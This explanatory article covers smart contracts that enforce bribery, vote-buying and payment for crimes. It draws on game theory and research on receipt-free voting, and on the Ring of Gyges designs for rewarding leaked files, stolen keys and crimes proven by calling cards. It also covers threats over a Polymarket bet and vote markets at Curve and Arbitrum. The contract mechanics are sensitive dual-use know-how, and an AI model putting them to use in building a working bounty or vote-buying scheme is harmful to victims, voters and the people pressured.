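# Smart contracts that enforce bribery, vote-buying and other harmful commitments

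## How a promise to reward wrongdoing becomes credible

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single owner controls. The program can hold money and moves it by fixed rules that no party can override, including the person who wrote them. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and vote with strangers whose names they may never learn. Such deals are usually called "trustless" because neither side has to rely on the other's honesty, only on the system that enforces the terms.

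The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* treats smart contracts as a technical substitute for trust in people and institutions, and infers that criminals, who can rarely rely on either, are likely to be among those who benefit. Since 2015, researchers have designed contracts that would pay for stolen secrets, buy votes, run hidden cartels and bribe the operators of a blockchain. The designs differ greatly, but they all address the old problem that an offer to reward wrongdoing is hard to believe.

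### A bargain in which either side can cheat

Suppose an act is worth 10 to a buyer, and the seller needs 1 to make up for the effort and risk of doing it. The buyer offers 4. If both keep their word, the buyer gains 6 and the seller gains 3, so both want the deal. Whether it happens depends on who moves last. The standard way to predict the outcome is backward induction, which starts with what the last mover would do and then works back to the earlier mover, who can foresee it.

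If the seller acts first, the buyer already has his 10 and will keep all of it rather than pay 4 and be left with 6. The seller foresees that she would end up 1 worse off, so she never acts. If the buyer pays first, the seller will keep the 4 and do nothing rather than do the act and end with 3. The buyer foresees a loss of 4, so he never pays. Either way both finish with zero, although the deal would have left them 9 better off in total.

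Escrow removes the buyer's option of keeping his money after the seller acts. He locks up his 4 in advance, on terms that release it to the seller if she proves the act by a deadline and return it to him if she doesn't. The seller now chooses between gaining 3 and gaining nothing, so she acts. The buyer chooses between gaining 6 and gaining nothing, so he locks up the money. Giving up the option makes his promise credible without making either of them more honest.

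A commitment here is a promise or threat that its maker either cannot break or would lose by breaking. The classic account is *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980). In one of his examples, a man who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the owner has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. But Schelling noted that the owner can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. With a smart contract, there is no third party to approach, so *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) models deploying one as an absolute commitment. In practice, the commitment can be no more absolute than the code and the blockchain it runs on.

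A credible promise needs enforcement as well as the will to keep it. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because lenders would avoid a firm they could not take to court. He argues that enforcement requires an authority that can punish or coerce and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Escrow takes care of the punishment in advance, so most of the difficulty is in proving that the seller performed. If she can forge the proof for less than the 1 it costs her to perform, she will, and the buyer loses 4 for nothing. Occasionally rejecting a genuine proof matters much less, because a seller who cares only about her average return will still go ahead if her chance of payment is better than one in four.

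This arithmetic is the same whether or not the act is wrong. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) is a research agenda for machines that help people and other machines achieve joint gains. It lists commitment among the capabilities that cooperation needs, because commitment overcomes the incentive to renege, but warns that such capabilities can also serve exclusion and coercion. The game above does not include outsiders' losses, so the deal goes through even if an outsider loses 50 when the seller acts.

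### Holding the money and checking the proof

Escrow long predates computers. Schelling notes that two people who distrust each other can have a third person, whom both trust, hold the stakes. However, that person may keep them. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019), a catalogue of threats and defences, recommends rules that allow the money to go only to the buyer or the seller, with a timeout to prevent it from being locked forever. An early version of OpenBazaar, an online marketplace, used smart contracts for trading but had no timeout. A program can apply both rules without a human custodian, but it still needs a way to verify that the seller has performed.

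*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a contract for selling a digital file in which each side locks up a deposit on top of the price. The contract uses cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that allow a program to recognise data, to detect lies. A seller who sends a false file loses her deposit. A buyer who falsifies his response loses his, and the seller still receives the price. If the buyer submits garbage, both sides lose their deposits and the buyer also loses his payment. Backward induction leaves a single equilibrium, in which both are honest, the seller gets the price and the buyer gets the value of the file less the price. This is a fair exchange, meaning that either both sides get what they agreed or neither does.

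Physical goods and services have no cryptographic hash that a smart contract can check. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) settles disputes over them with a wager, in which buyer and seller each bet that they can convince an arbiter. The strong form of its security result assumes that the arbiter leans towards the honest party, so the contract still depends on human judgement.

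A contract that depends on information from outside its blockchain, such as a share price or the text of a web page, needs an oracle, a source that reports that information. Oracles widen the range of acts a contract can pay for, but anyone who can corrupt the oracle can decide who gets the money.

Some schemes add a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its code and data. Remote attestation is a signed proof, sent over a network, that an enclave is running a particular program. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* describes the familiar use of assuring a film distributor that a customer's device will not copy a rented film. It then applies the idea to voters, whose signing keys could sit in an enclave that lets even their owners use them only as a vote buyer's policy allows. Flaws in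 the hardware would weaken any such scheme.

### Why these bargains ordinarily fail

Hacking Distributed gives three reasons why vote markets usually fail. Buying votes is generally a crime, a secret ballot hides whether the voter complied, and the voter has no guarantee that the buyer will pay. The same reasons apply fairly well to other corrupt bargains. Payment is uncertain because a cheated party can't go to court to enforce the deal.

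English judges have followed this line since 1775, when Lord Mansfield declared in *Holman v Johnson* that "no court will lend its aid" to a claim that rests on an immoral or illegal act. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the UK Supreme Court justified the rule on the grounds that nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing and that the law should not condone what it forbids. Yet all nine justices agreed, though they disagreed about the reasoning, that Mr Mirza had to return £620,000 that Mr Patel had given him to bet on a bank's share price with inside information. The expected tip never came, and Mr Mirza had kept the money without placing any bets.

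Mr Patel corresponds to the buyer who pays first in the game. The order for repayment put both men back where they started, without enforcing their bargain. A buyer in his position may therefore recover his payment of 4 if he is willing to describe the scheme to a judge under his own name. But a seller who has done the deed and wants her fee is asking the court to enforce the bargain, which courts refuse to do under Mansfield's maxim.

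Schelling noticed that the law's refusal to enforce illegal contracts gives great power to anyone who can enforce them privately. During Prohibition, the law did not protect liquor labels, so only the bigger gangs could vouch for what was in the bottle, which helped them monopolise the trade. He also cites a 1929 article on price-fixing in the garment trade, where the price-fixers paid for explosions to punish those who cut prices. A smart contract can provide some of this enforcement for people who have no gang.

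### The secret ballot as a barrier to commitment

In 2008 a teenager in Minnesota offered his vote on eBay with a minimum bid of $10. Nobody bid, and he faced a felony charge. Benlog's *Understanding the Freakonomics of the Secret Ballot* (2008) discusses the economist Steven Levitt's view that the lack of bids was a sign that one vote is worth almost nothing, since it almost never decides a presidential election. Another explanation, which may be just as good, is that a winning bidder could not have seen how the teenager voted in the booth.

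Schelling called the secret ballot "a device to rob the voter of his power to sell his vote." A buyer can lock up money for a bribe but can't make its release depend on how the voter voted, because the voter has no proof to show. Schelling insists that the secrecy must be mandatory. If voters could waive it, a buyer would pay only those who did, and a thug could demand that they do. Mandatory secrecy also makes voters poor targets for threats, because they can't prove that they obeyed.

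Buyers have ways around this, but most work poorly. They can tie payment to something they can observe, as in Schelling's example of a bribe due only if the right candidate wins, but this gives the seller little incentive. Suppose she has a one in 10,000 chance of being the pivotal voter, whose vote decides the result. A payment of 4 on victory then raises her expected payment by only 0.0004 if she votes as agreed, while she loses 1 by doing so. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) describes two more effective ways. Buyers can rely on some sellers feeling duty-bound to vote as they promised. A party can also pay its own supporters to vote or its opponents' supporters to stay at home, because anyone can see who went to the polls. In New York, parties did this in response to the introduction of the secret ballot in the late nineteenth century.

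Electronic voting reopened the problem because designers wanted each voter to be able to check that the count included her vote, and evidence that satisfies the voter may also satisfy a buyer. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, observed that all earlier verifiable protocols let voters carry away such a receipt, and so lost the "plausible deniability" of the polling booth. They wanted elections to be receipt-free, meaning that a voter can't prove how she voted even if she wants to, so she can take a bribe and still vote as she pleases. This proved hard to achieve, and other cryptographers later showed that Tuinstra and Benaloh's own scheme was not receipt-free.

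Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2013), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, argue that receipt-freeness would not be enough anyway, and describe three attacks that get past it:

- Randomization: the attacker makes a voter submit randomly composed ballot material. He may never learn whom she voted for, but in a district that leans against him it is enough to turn her vote into noise.
- Forced abstention: he orders her to stay away, then checks the public record of who voted. This is turnout-buying again, with better records.
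- Simulation: he buys or extorts her private key, confirms that it is genuine, and votes in her place.

Their stronger property, coercion resistance, requires that an attacker be unable to tell whether a voter complied, even if he demanded that she vote a certain way, abstain or hand over her keys. In their design, each voter receives a secret credential at registration, and her ballot carries the encrypted credential instead of her name. The officials who count the votes shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with an encrypted list of valid ones, without learning which voter holds which credential. The voter can give a vote buyer a fake credential and let him watch a ballot go in with it. That ballot will not count, and she can vote herself with the real credential.

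The scheme requires registration free of interference and an anonymous channel for casting ballots. It also cannot allow write-in candidates, since a buyer could assign each seller a random string as a name and look for it in the published tally. The counting work grows with the square of the number of voters, so ten times as many voters means a hundred times the work. For votes on an open blockchain, the registration requirement is the main difficulty. Hacking Distributed points out that users there generate their own keys with no trusted authority present.

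### Five questions for every case

The game and the ballot suggest five questions to put to any contract for a harmful act.

1. What act does the seller prove? The contract pays for the evidence, and the evidence may cover less than the buyer wanted. Proof that someone turned out to vote buys turnout.
2. Who holds the money? A human custodian can steal it or cancel the deal. A contract can do neither, unless its code has a flaw or its oracle lies.
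3. Can the seller undo the act? A leaked file stays leaked. A vote that she can change until the poll closes is not worth paying for until then, and a voter with a fake credential has in effect undone her act in advance.
4. Who can see the deal? On a public blockchain, more or less everyone. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) studies contracts that bribe validators, the participants who lock up funds for the right to propose and confirm blocks, and concedes that visible identities and payments may put them off.
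5. Who bears the harm? Buyer and seller share a gain of 9 in the example, and enforcement secures it for them. Whether anyone should want the deal to work depends on what it costs the people who never agreed to it.

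## Contracts that pay for leaked secrets, stolen keys and physical crimes

A buyer may get something useless even when the seller's evidence satisfies the contract. Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) ran into this problem repeatedly in *The Ring of Gyges*, which began the study of criminal smart contracts, their term for programs that pay for crimes. They were writing soon after the 2015 launch of Ethereum, the first blockchain to run general-purpose smart contracts. Bitcoin could already enforce a few simple conditions on payments, and they wanted to know whether Ethereum would let criminals do more.

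They found that a fair exchange can still leave the buyer with something worthless. For example, a thief may deliver the key specified in a contract and collect the agreed reward, even though the key's owner cancelled it that morning. They therefore require a stronger property, "commission-fairness": the contract must guarantee both the crime and a commensurate payment, or neither. The requirements depend on what the buyer wants, so they define the property separately for each crime. They assume that the blockchain computes correctly but does not keep data private, that buyer and seller will each cheat or abandon the deal whenever they would gain from it, and that an attacker can change the order in which messages reach the contract.

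### Leaked secrets

The site Darkleaks ran a market for leaks on Bitcoin, where the public could pool money to buy films, trade secrets or government secrets. The seller split a file into segments, 100 by default, and released a random 20 as a free sample. Buyers then paid for the rest. Collecting the payment for a segment automatically disclosed its decryption key, so the seller could not take the money and withhold the segment.

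She could still cheat by leaving the payments uncollected until the film had opened in cinemas, when the leak had lost its value, or by collecting on everything except the last few minutes. The site also derived the keys that controlled the payments from the segments themselves. This was a plain mistake, because a studio with the original film could compute those keys and take the thief's earnings.

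Fairness here means that the seller is paid only if she leaks the whole secret before a deadline. The repaired contract ties every segment to one master key, which the seller submits in sealed form at the start and cannot change afterwards. The contract picks a random sample of segments, and the seller unlocks them and proves that their keys come from the sealed master key. Buyers who like the sample then pledge money. When the seller reveals the master key, the whole file becomes readable and she receives all the pledges in the same step. If she misses the deadline, the buyers can take their money back. A variant delivers the master key to a single buyer, which Darkleaks could not do.

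The sample remains a weakness. If a seller includes one worthless segment in a file of 100, a sample of 20 has an 80% chance of missing it. If five segments are worthless (they could be the end of the film), the chance of missing all of them is still about 32%. With 20 worthless segments, it drops below 1%. The contract therefore protects buyers much better against a file that is mostly worthless than against one that lacks its most valuable part.

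The working version on Ethereum needed little computation beyond hashing, and each hash took about four microseconds on an ordinary processor. It was the only one of the paper's three contracts that criminals could have deployed in full with the tools available at the time.

### Stolen keys

A program can check whether a stolen private key is genuine, because the key has a public counterpart that anyone can look up. A thief can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove to the contract that an encrypted message to the buyer contains the right key. One example is the signing key of a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Whoever holds that key can forge certificates, which could be used to pass off malware as a software update.

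The obvious contract pays the first person to submit a valid proof, but both the victim and the buyer can exploit it. The victim can revoke its key, making it useless, and then submit it to collect the reward. The buyer can decrypt the key from the thief's claim as soon as she sends it and get his own claim processed first, so he obtains the key and recovers his money.

The repaired contract takes claims in two stages to stop the buyer from submitting one ahead of the thief's. The thief registers a sealed claim and opens it only after the blockchain has recorded it. Because the victim may revoke the key, the contract also delays the reward and pays a small fee to anyone who brings evidence that the key is no longer valid. If such evidence arrives almost at once, the thief gets nothing. Once the key has lasted a minimum period, she is guaranteed more than half the reward, and her share then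 rises towards the full sum. The rationale is that a buyer can get most of the value out of such a key very quickly.

One objection, from a computing blog's summary of the paper (also titled *The ring of Gyges*), is that this may not be enough, since a victim who revokes its key and claims immediately might collect before anyone notices. The objection has some force because the size of the reward depends on when somebody presents evidence of the revocation, which may be well after the revocation happens. But ordinary users can easily obtain this evidence, and the buyer, whose money is at stake, can present it too, so the victim would be counting on all of them to be slow.

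Since a blockchain is public, the victim can also see the offer and watch for a successful claim. One proposed contract hides which victim was affected by paying for any one of a large set of keys and checking the proof without revealing which key it concerns. A company on a list of 500 would see that someone had sold a key but not whether the key was its own.

Juels and colleagues timed the computation on a rented Amazon server. The thief's proof for an RSA-2048 key, a common type, took 133 seconds on one processor thread and 55 seconds on four. For another type, ECDSA P256, it took 326 seconds on one thread and 151 on four. Extending the offer from one victim to 500 added almost nothing to the thief's work, but raised the time to check the proof for an RSA key from about 10 to 32 milliseconds. They estimated that the thief would pay under a dollar for computing.

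These figures cover only the proof. The theft is presumably harder, and the contract doesn't make it easier. The design also depended on features that Ethereum's developers were still planning. It needed a one-time setup by someone both sides trusted, because a thief who knew the setup's secrets could prove false claims.

### Acts in the physical world

No program can check an act of vandalism or arson directly, so the contract has to rely on an oracle, in this case a digitally signed data feed. If a news report of the crime were enough to trigger payment, anyone who read it could claim the reward. The proposed solution is a calling card, an unpredictable detail that the perpetrator chooses beforehand, submits to the contract in sealed form, and reveals after the act. The feed must then confirm that the crime happened and that the detail matches. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example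 of a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument, where news reports would settle whether the detail was genuine.

The only such contract that Juels and colleagues specify in the body of their paper pays for defacing a website. The calling card is a long random string, impossible to guess in advance, that has to appear on the defaced page. They estimated that a contract would need about 10 milliseconds to check the signature on a 100-kilobyte copy of the page, but they had to assume that somebody would supply the signed copies.

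Physical crimes are harder to attribute because newspaper reports don't contain random strings. If the calling card is only a day and a city, a few thousand guesses will probably include the right one, so a stranger could submit them all and take the perpetrator's reward. One remedy is a more unusual detail, such as an odd pseudonym under which the perpetrator claims responsibility to the press.

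Another way to deter guessing is to require a deposit with every sealed entry. If the reward is 100,000 and the best guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, that guess is worth about 100 on average, so a deposit somewhat above 100 makes guessing unprofitable. The real perpetrator must also put down the deposit, and loses it if he fails or if the newspapers leave out his detail.

Payment depends heavily on what reporters publish. The detail must be too odd for anyone to guess but certain to be reported. If the police withhold it, the contract can't pay. A correct calling card proves only that its owner knew about the crime in advance, and an accomplice or an eavesdropper could have known too. The paper gives no security proof for these contracts, because a proof would require a model of the physical world. It suggests that a buyer who fears one news source will suppress the story could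 name several. That helps if one source goes silent, but if any one of them can trigger payment, a false report from a single source could make the buyer pay.

### The forecast after ten years

The 2016 paper predicted that criminals would "undoubtedly devise" contracts beyond the ones it described. Ten years later, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still lists them under "Future Risk". Juels has since written *The Oracle*, a novel about a rogue contract that offers a bounty for an assassination. According to a review of the novel, he says the contracts in it are not feasible with today's technology and may never be.

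His caution applies to physical crimes. Contracts for leaks and stolen keys face no comparable obstacle, yet none is known to have paid out. That is fairly good evidence that they are rare, because an offer must be public to attract strangers, and a blockchain keeps a record of it. It is weaker evidence about deals between people who were already in contact.

Criminals have used smart contracts for other purposes. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites a study of Forsage, a pyramid scheme that ran on a smart contract. A pyramid scheme uses the contract to take money from its participants, so nobody needs to prove a crime to collect the money.

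One likely reason for the rarity is that most criminals can manage without a trustless deal. In the earlier example of a buyer who pays 4 in advance, cheating leaves the seller only 1 better off than keeping her word. But if the buyer will come back as long as she keeps her word, each further deal earns her another 3. If the chance of another deal after each one is greater than one in four, she earns more by keeping her word, so the buyer can safely pay first without a contract.

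Juels and colleagues note that the trade in "zero-days", attacks on software flaws that the developers don't yet know about, relies heavily on reputation because a seller can hardly demonstrate one without giving it away. Illicit marketplaces such as Silk Road could hold a customer's payment until the goods arrived, but the operator might run off with it. Extortionists don't need such an intermediary. The paper cites a report that CryptoLocker, a program that locked victims' files until they paid, brought in hundreds of millions of dollars with the help of ordinary Bitcoin payments.

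The authors knew this, but regarded criminal reputation systems as fragile and open to infiltration, citing examples such as DarkMarket, a cybercrime site that turned out to be an FBI sting. A contract has no operator for the police to replace, although a detective could still post an offer of his own. Contracts are most useful for one-off deals between strangers in which a program can verify what is being sold, and such deals are probably a small part of crime. Even then, the seller has to turn her reward into usable money, and the paper cites research that found it hard to cash out large sums anonymously.

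### Bets on events that bettors can influence

Prediction markets are the closest thing in wide use to a calling-card contract. On Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, people buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens. If a share costs 5 cents and pays $1, someone able to cause the event could turn $5,000 into $100,000. The money comes from those who bet against the event, so someone who wanted it to happen could offer a disguised bounty by betting heavily that it would not. An essay called "Assassination Politics" proposed such markets with anonymous digital cash in 1995–96, before Bitcoin existed.

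A market of this kind needs no calling card because it pays everyone who bet on the right side, whether or not they took part in the event. But the perpetrator can win no more than others have staked against him, and his own buying raises the price he pays.

In March 2026 a Polymarket bet put pressure on the oracle. Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent at the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on March 10 and hurt nobody. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), which carries a Washington Post investigation, reports that the bet was on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel that day, not counting intercepted missiles. Some users argued that the explosion was only debris from an interception, and strangers began asking Fabian to correct his story.

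The requests turned into threats. A man calling himself Haim wrote that if Fabian made him lose his $900,000 bet, "we will invest no less than that to finish you." He also offered "money in your pocket" if Fabian changed the article. The Post reviewed the messages. Fabian admitted he had considered giving in, since the detail hardly mattered to anyone else, but he expected the bettors to come back with more demands. He went to the police and published an account of what had happened. Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* adds that a bettor offered one of Fabian's colleagues at another publication a share of the winnings for getting the story changed.

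About $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, and bettors added another $7 million during the dispute. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency token, so the later bettors were in effect betting on how the token holders would vote. As more money came to depend on the few lines Fabian had already written, bettors had more to gain from getting him to change them. Fabian had never agreed to act as an oracle, and a calling-card contract that relied on news reports would put other journalists in the same position. The people pressuring them would already be involved in crime.

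Other cases involve people betting on events they knew about in advance. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket user won $400,000 by betting on the fall of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro hours before US forces seized him. Police later arrested an American soldier over such a bet, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026), an opinion piece, says the soldier took part in the operation. In Israel, prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports the arrest of an air force officer as well.

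In these cases, soldiers are accused of using secrets to win bets. The reports contain no claim that anyone launched or altered an attack because of a bet. So the case that prediction markets lead people to cause the events they bet on still rests mostly on an argument about incentives. The threats to Fabian are firmer evidence of a different harm, since the bet gave strangers a reason to threaten a man who had no part in it.

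### Ways to stop such contracts

Because Polymarket is a company, the authorities can put pressure on it. It banned the accounts involved in the threats and said it would pass on their details. Kalshi, a rival approved to serve American customers, does not allow bets on a person's death, and refused to pay out on bets that Iran's Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be ousted. Users complained, but a rule like this removes the reward for killing someone.

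US Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in March 2026 to ban bets on sensitive government operations. ReadWrite's *Death threats over Polymarket bet spark scrutiny* reports that Murphy and other senators also urged the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, to act against "death contracts".

A contract that runs on a blockchain with no company behind it is harder to police. Juels and colleagues consider two older proposals. One is to blacklist coins that have passed through criminal transactions. Cryptocurrency users have responded badly to this, because money works as cash only if every coin is as good as any other. The other is to let a trusted party trace payments that would otherwise stay anonymous. Users would have to register their identities, which many would refuse to do. It is also unclear who should have the authority to blacklist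 coins or trace payments.

Their own proposal is a blockchain on which an authority, a group of authorities or a suitable set of users could remove a contract. They see its main advantage as not requiring anyone to register. They leave open who the authorities would be, how removal would work and whether users would accept it, and the blog summary expresses doubt that users would. Some of the objections would come from honest users, because anyone who could cancel a bounty for a stolen key could also cancel a loan or a sale, and could take bribes to do it.

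Removal would also have to come before payment. It could work against a reward for a crime not yet committed, because the offer must stay public until someone accepts it. It would do much less against the sale of a secret, because the seller already has the file and can offer it again.

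## Buying votes openly on a blockchain

Contracts for stolen keys or vandalism need proof that the seller has done what the buyer wanted. A vote-buying contract can do without this proof if the voting system accepts votes from smart contracts, because the seller can lock her coins in a contract that casts the vote itself.

Many blockchain projects are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that govern shared funds or software by voting, usually with one vote per token. Most of these votes end up on a public record where a buyer can look them up, so they lack the protection of a secret ballot.

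### The CarbonVote contract

In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels published a working vote-buying contract in the Hacking Distributed post on dark DAOs. The contract targeted CarbonVote, a system for polling holders of Ether, Ethereum's currency. In CarbonVote's most important poll, in 2016, holders voted on whether Ethereum should alter its records to recover a huge sum stolen from an investment fund called The DAO. Holders voted by sending a transaction to a "yes" or "no" address, and a later vote replaced an earlier one. When voting ended, the system added up the Ether in the accounts on each side.

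The contract was a demonstration, written after that poll had closed. It would buy "yes" votes as follows:

1. Buyers pay Ether into a fund called BRIBEPOOL, which is open to anyone who wants to contribute.
2. A voter locks her own Ether in the contract and receives one token, called a VOTECOIN, for each Ether.
3. At the end of the poll, the contract votes yes with all the Ether it holds.
4. After the poll, anyone with a VOTECOIN can exchange it for one Ether.

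The voter's share of BRIBEPOOL can reach her when she locks her Ether, in instalments, or both.

The lock stops a voter from taking the money and then switching her vote to no, or moving her Ether to another account before the count, so the buyer can safely pay her at once. The buyer's bribe is also in escrow. The voter's Ether can only go back to whoever holds the VOTECOIN.

Without a lock, the buyer would have to wait for the final count or keep raising the payment so that voters had a reason to stay. In another proposed version, voters keep their Ether and an oracle reads CarbonVote's published records to determine whom to pay.

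VOTECOIN is tradable, which increases the supply of votes. Suppose a voter locks 10 Ether for a bribe of 0.1 Ether, then needs the money before the poll ends. She can sell her 10 VOTECOIN for, say, 9.98 Ether to someone willing to wait. She ends up with 10.08 Ether, and the buyer earns 0.02 Ether. Neither of them has to care about the poll. The votes stay committed whoever owns the tokens, because the Ether stays in the contract.

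Hacking Distributed concludes that holders who don't care about the result should always join if they have nothing to lose. In practice, they could lose their Ether to a flaw in the code, and a bad result could lower its price. But a lower price would hurt every holder, including those who refused the bribe, and one small holder's votes almost never change the result. Refusing therefore does little to protect her, and with some offers a briber can exploit this to buy votes for almost nothing. Turnout in blockchain votes is also very low, so many potential sellers would be giving up a vote they weren't going to use.

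The contract has drawbacks for the buyer. Everyone can see roughly how many votes he has bought, and the people who run the blockchain could refuse to process the transactions. He also pays people who would have voted yes anyway, since the contract cannot distinguish them from those who changed their vote for the money.

### Paying voters to direct Curve's rewards

The largest open markets for blockchain votes formed around Curve, an exchange where traders swap cryptocurrencies using pools of money that other people supply. Curve rewards the suppliers with newly issued CRV tokens. People who lock up CRV for up to four years can vote on how Curve divides the new tokens between pools. A project that has issued its own coin wants a large pool for it, so that people can trade the coin without moving its price much. The project can attract suppliers by paying them directly or by paying CRV voters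 to send Curve's rewards to its pool.

Convex made these votes easier to buy in bulk. It gathers CRV from many holders, locks it permanently and votes with it as a bloc. People who lock Convex's own token, CVX, decide how the bloc votes. On Votium, a marketplace for CVX votes, projects offer a payment for votes for a particular pool, and the CVX holders who vote for it split the payment in proportion to their votes.

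If a project offers $10,000 and attracts 100,000 votes, each vote earns 10 cents. If another pool pays 20 cents, some voters will switch to it, and payments per vote will tend to even out. The project gains as long as a dollar of payments brings more than a dollar of new CRV to its pool.

Colebrander and Nave describe a similar marketplace, Hidden Hand, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. It had handled over $35 million in payments, openly called bribes, across 19 partner projects. They point out that the system favours richer projects and encourages people to vote for whatever pays best. Other CRV holders lose out if new tokens go to pools that traders have little use for.

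Still, the votes sold in these markets have a fairly narrow use. They decide who receives a reward, and a voter who has locked CRV for four years will feel at least some of the effects of voting badly. Defenders of vote-buying at Arbitrum later cited Curve and Convex as precedents, but they were defending the sale of general voting power, which can decide who holds office and how a DAO spends its money.

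### Five Ether for 19.3 million votes

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum while relying on Ethereum for security. Holders of its token, ARB, can delegate their votes and keep the tokens. LobbyFi, a marketplace for voting power, collects these delegations and sells the combined votes on each proposal separately. A buyer can take all the votes at a fixed price in Ether. Otherwise, rival groups can bid for different options, and the highest-bidding group decides how LobbyFi votes, provided its bid is at least 10% of the fixed price. If no group bids that much, LobbyFi abstains.

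LobbyFi depends on trust much more than the CarbonVote contract does. Its team sets the prices, decides which votes to sell, and says it withholds proposals that look harmful. Until early 2025 it controlled well under 1% of the votes cast in most Arbitrum decisions. Then one wallet delegated more than 18 million ARB to it, which raised its share to 10% or more.

One sale drew attention during an election for three seats on the committee overseeing OpCo, a new organisation meant to carry out the DAO's plans. Voting ran from March 27 to April 3, 2025. The Arbitrum Foundation reported in *DAO Discussion*, the forum thread it opened after the election, that a user called hitmonlee.eth had paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of their value. All the votes went to one candidate, Joseph Schiarizzi,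 who said he had not asked for them.

LobbyFi explained the price in its *OpCo* post. A committee member would earn $7,500 a month for a year (about 47.1 ETH) plus a bonus of 100,000 ARB (about 18.7 ETH). The total, about 66 ETH, was 13 times what LobbyFi charged for the votes. LobbyFi considered the election safe because the Foundation had approved the candidates. The Foundation replied that it had screened them for things like conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and had left voters to judge who would do the job well.

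Several reports suggested that the purchase had worked. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) said the purchase "helped secure a seat" for Schiarizzi and dated it to April 6, three days after voting closed. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* said he was projected to earn the 66 ETH.

Schiarizzi lost the election, finishing fourth with 26.31 million votes, according to the tally on Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* election page. Patrick McCorry had 54.59 million, A.J. Warner 50.21 million and Frisson 40.74 million, and the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2025) confirms that these three took the seats. Schiarizzi needed about 14.4 million more votes to overtake Frisson. Without the bought votes, he would have had about 7 million and come sixth.

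It is unclear whether the purchase would have succeeded in secret. One delegate wrote that the public sale had let others respond by voting strategically for rival candidates, and Schiarizzi thought disclosing the votes had badly hurt his chances. Nobody has shown how many votes shifted as a result. But 19.3 million votes was more than a third of any winner's total and would have decided a closer race.

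Later in 2025 the security firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes for its own candidacy in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, whose 12 members can make emergency changes to the software and veto proposals. A participant in the discussion of blockful's *Governance Security* said the price was 1.4 ETH. The firm called the purchase a stress test and promised to resign if elected.

blockful wasn't elected. Entropy, a company that works on Arbitrum's governance, said delegates who had held back votes used them to push blockful out of the top six. Entropy also accused blockful of creating the danger it wanted the DAO to pay it to study. blockful answered that it had raised the problem months earlier and been ignored. The candidate lost in both known attempts to buy an Arbitrum election, but both purchases became public while other people could still vote. A buyer who waited until the last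 few minutes would leave them much less time to react.

### The case for an open market

Many of the delegates who replied to the Foundation opposed a ban, most often arguing that it wouldn't work. A buyer can pay a token holder privately, and LobbyFi could move its votes to new wallets as fast as the DAO disqualified the old ones. When the sale is public, everyone can at least see what has happened. This argument is reasonable. Some delegates went further and said that secret deals were already routine, but Colebrander and Nave found no confirmed evidence of such bribes at Arbitrum.

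Others argued that renting votes is no worse than buying tokens to vote with, which every token-based DAO allows. People can also borrow ARB and vote with it, and the lender may not realise that his tokens are influencing a decision, whereas an owner on LobbyFi knowingly offers his votes for sale and receives the payment. Supporters add that the market puts idle votes to use and gives passive holders a return. LobbyFi describes the existing system as a "7-party plutocracy" that it wants to make livelier.

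The sales so far only modestly support these last claims. Colebrander and Nave calculated that LobbyFi sold 5.202 ETH of votes at fixed prices in the first quarter of 2025, a return of about 0.2% for the people who had delegated to it. The committee purchase presumably accounted for nearly all of those sales. One wallet supplied over 92% of the ARB, so most of the return went to one large holder.

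LobbyFi also did little to reveal what influence was worth. In February and March 2025, its team set fixed prices from 0.45 to 18.85 ETH for roughly the same bloc of votes, depending on the proposal, and few people used the auctions. Someone bought about 20.1 million votes on one March proposal for 0.0652 ETH, or about $120. The fixed price for that vote was 0.65 ETH, so the buyer seems to have won the auction at the minimum bid, probably without competition.

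Vote-buying may have done some good in the case of Tribe DAO. In April 2022 an attacker took $80 million from lending pools run by the DAO, which voted to compensate the victims and then narrowly reversed its decision. Two victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, which together had lost about $21 million, publicly offered TRIBE holders roughly 10 cents a token, over $9 million in total, to support full repayment. In September the DAO voted to repay everyone.

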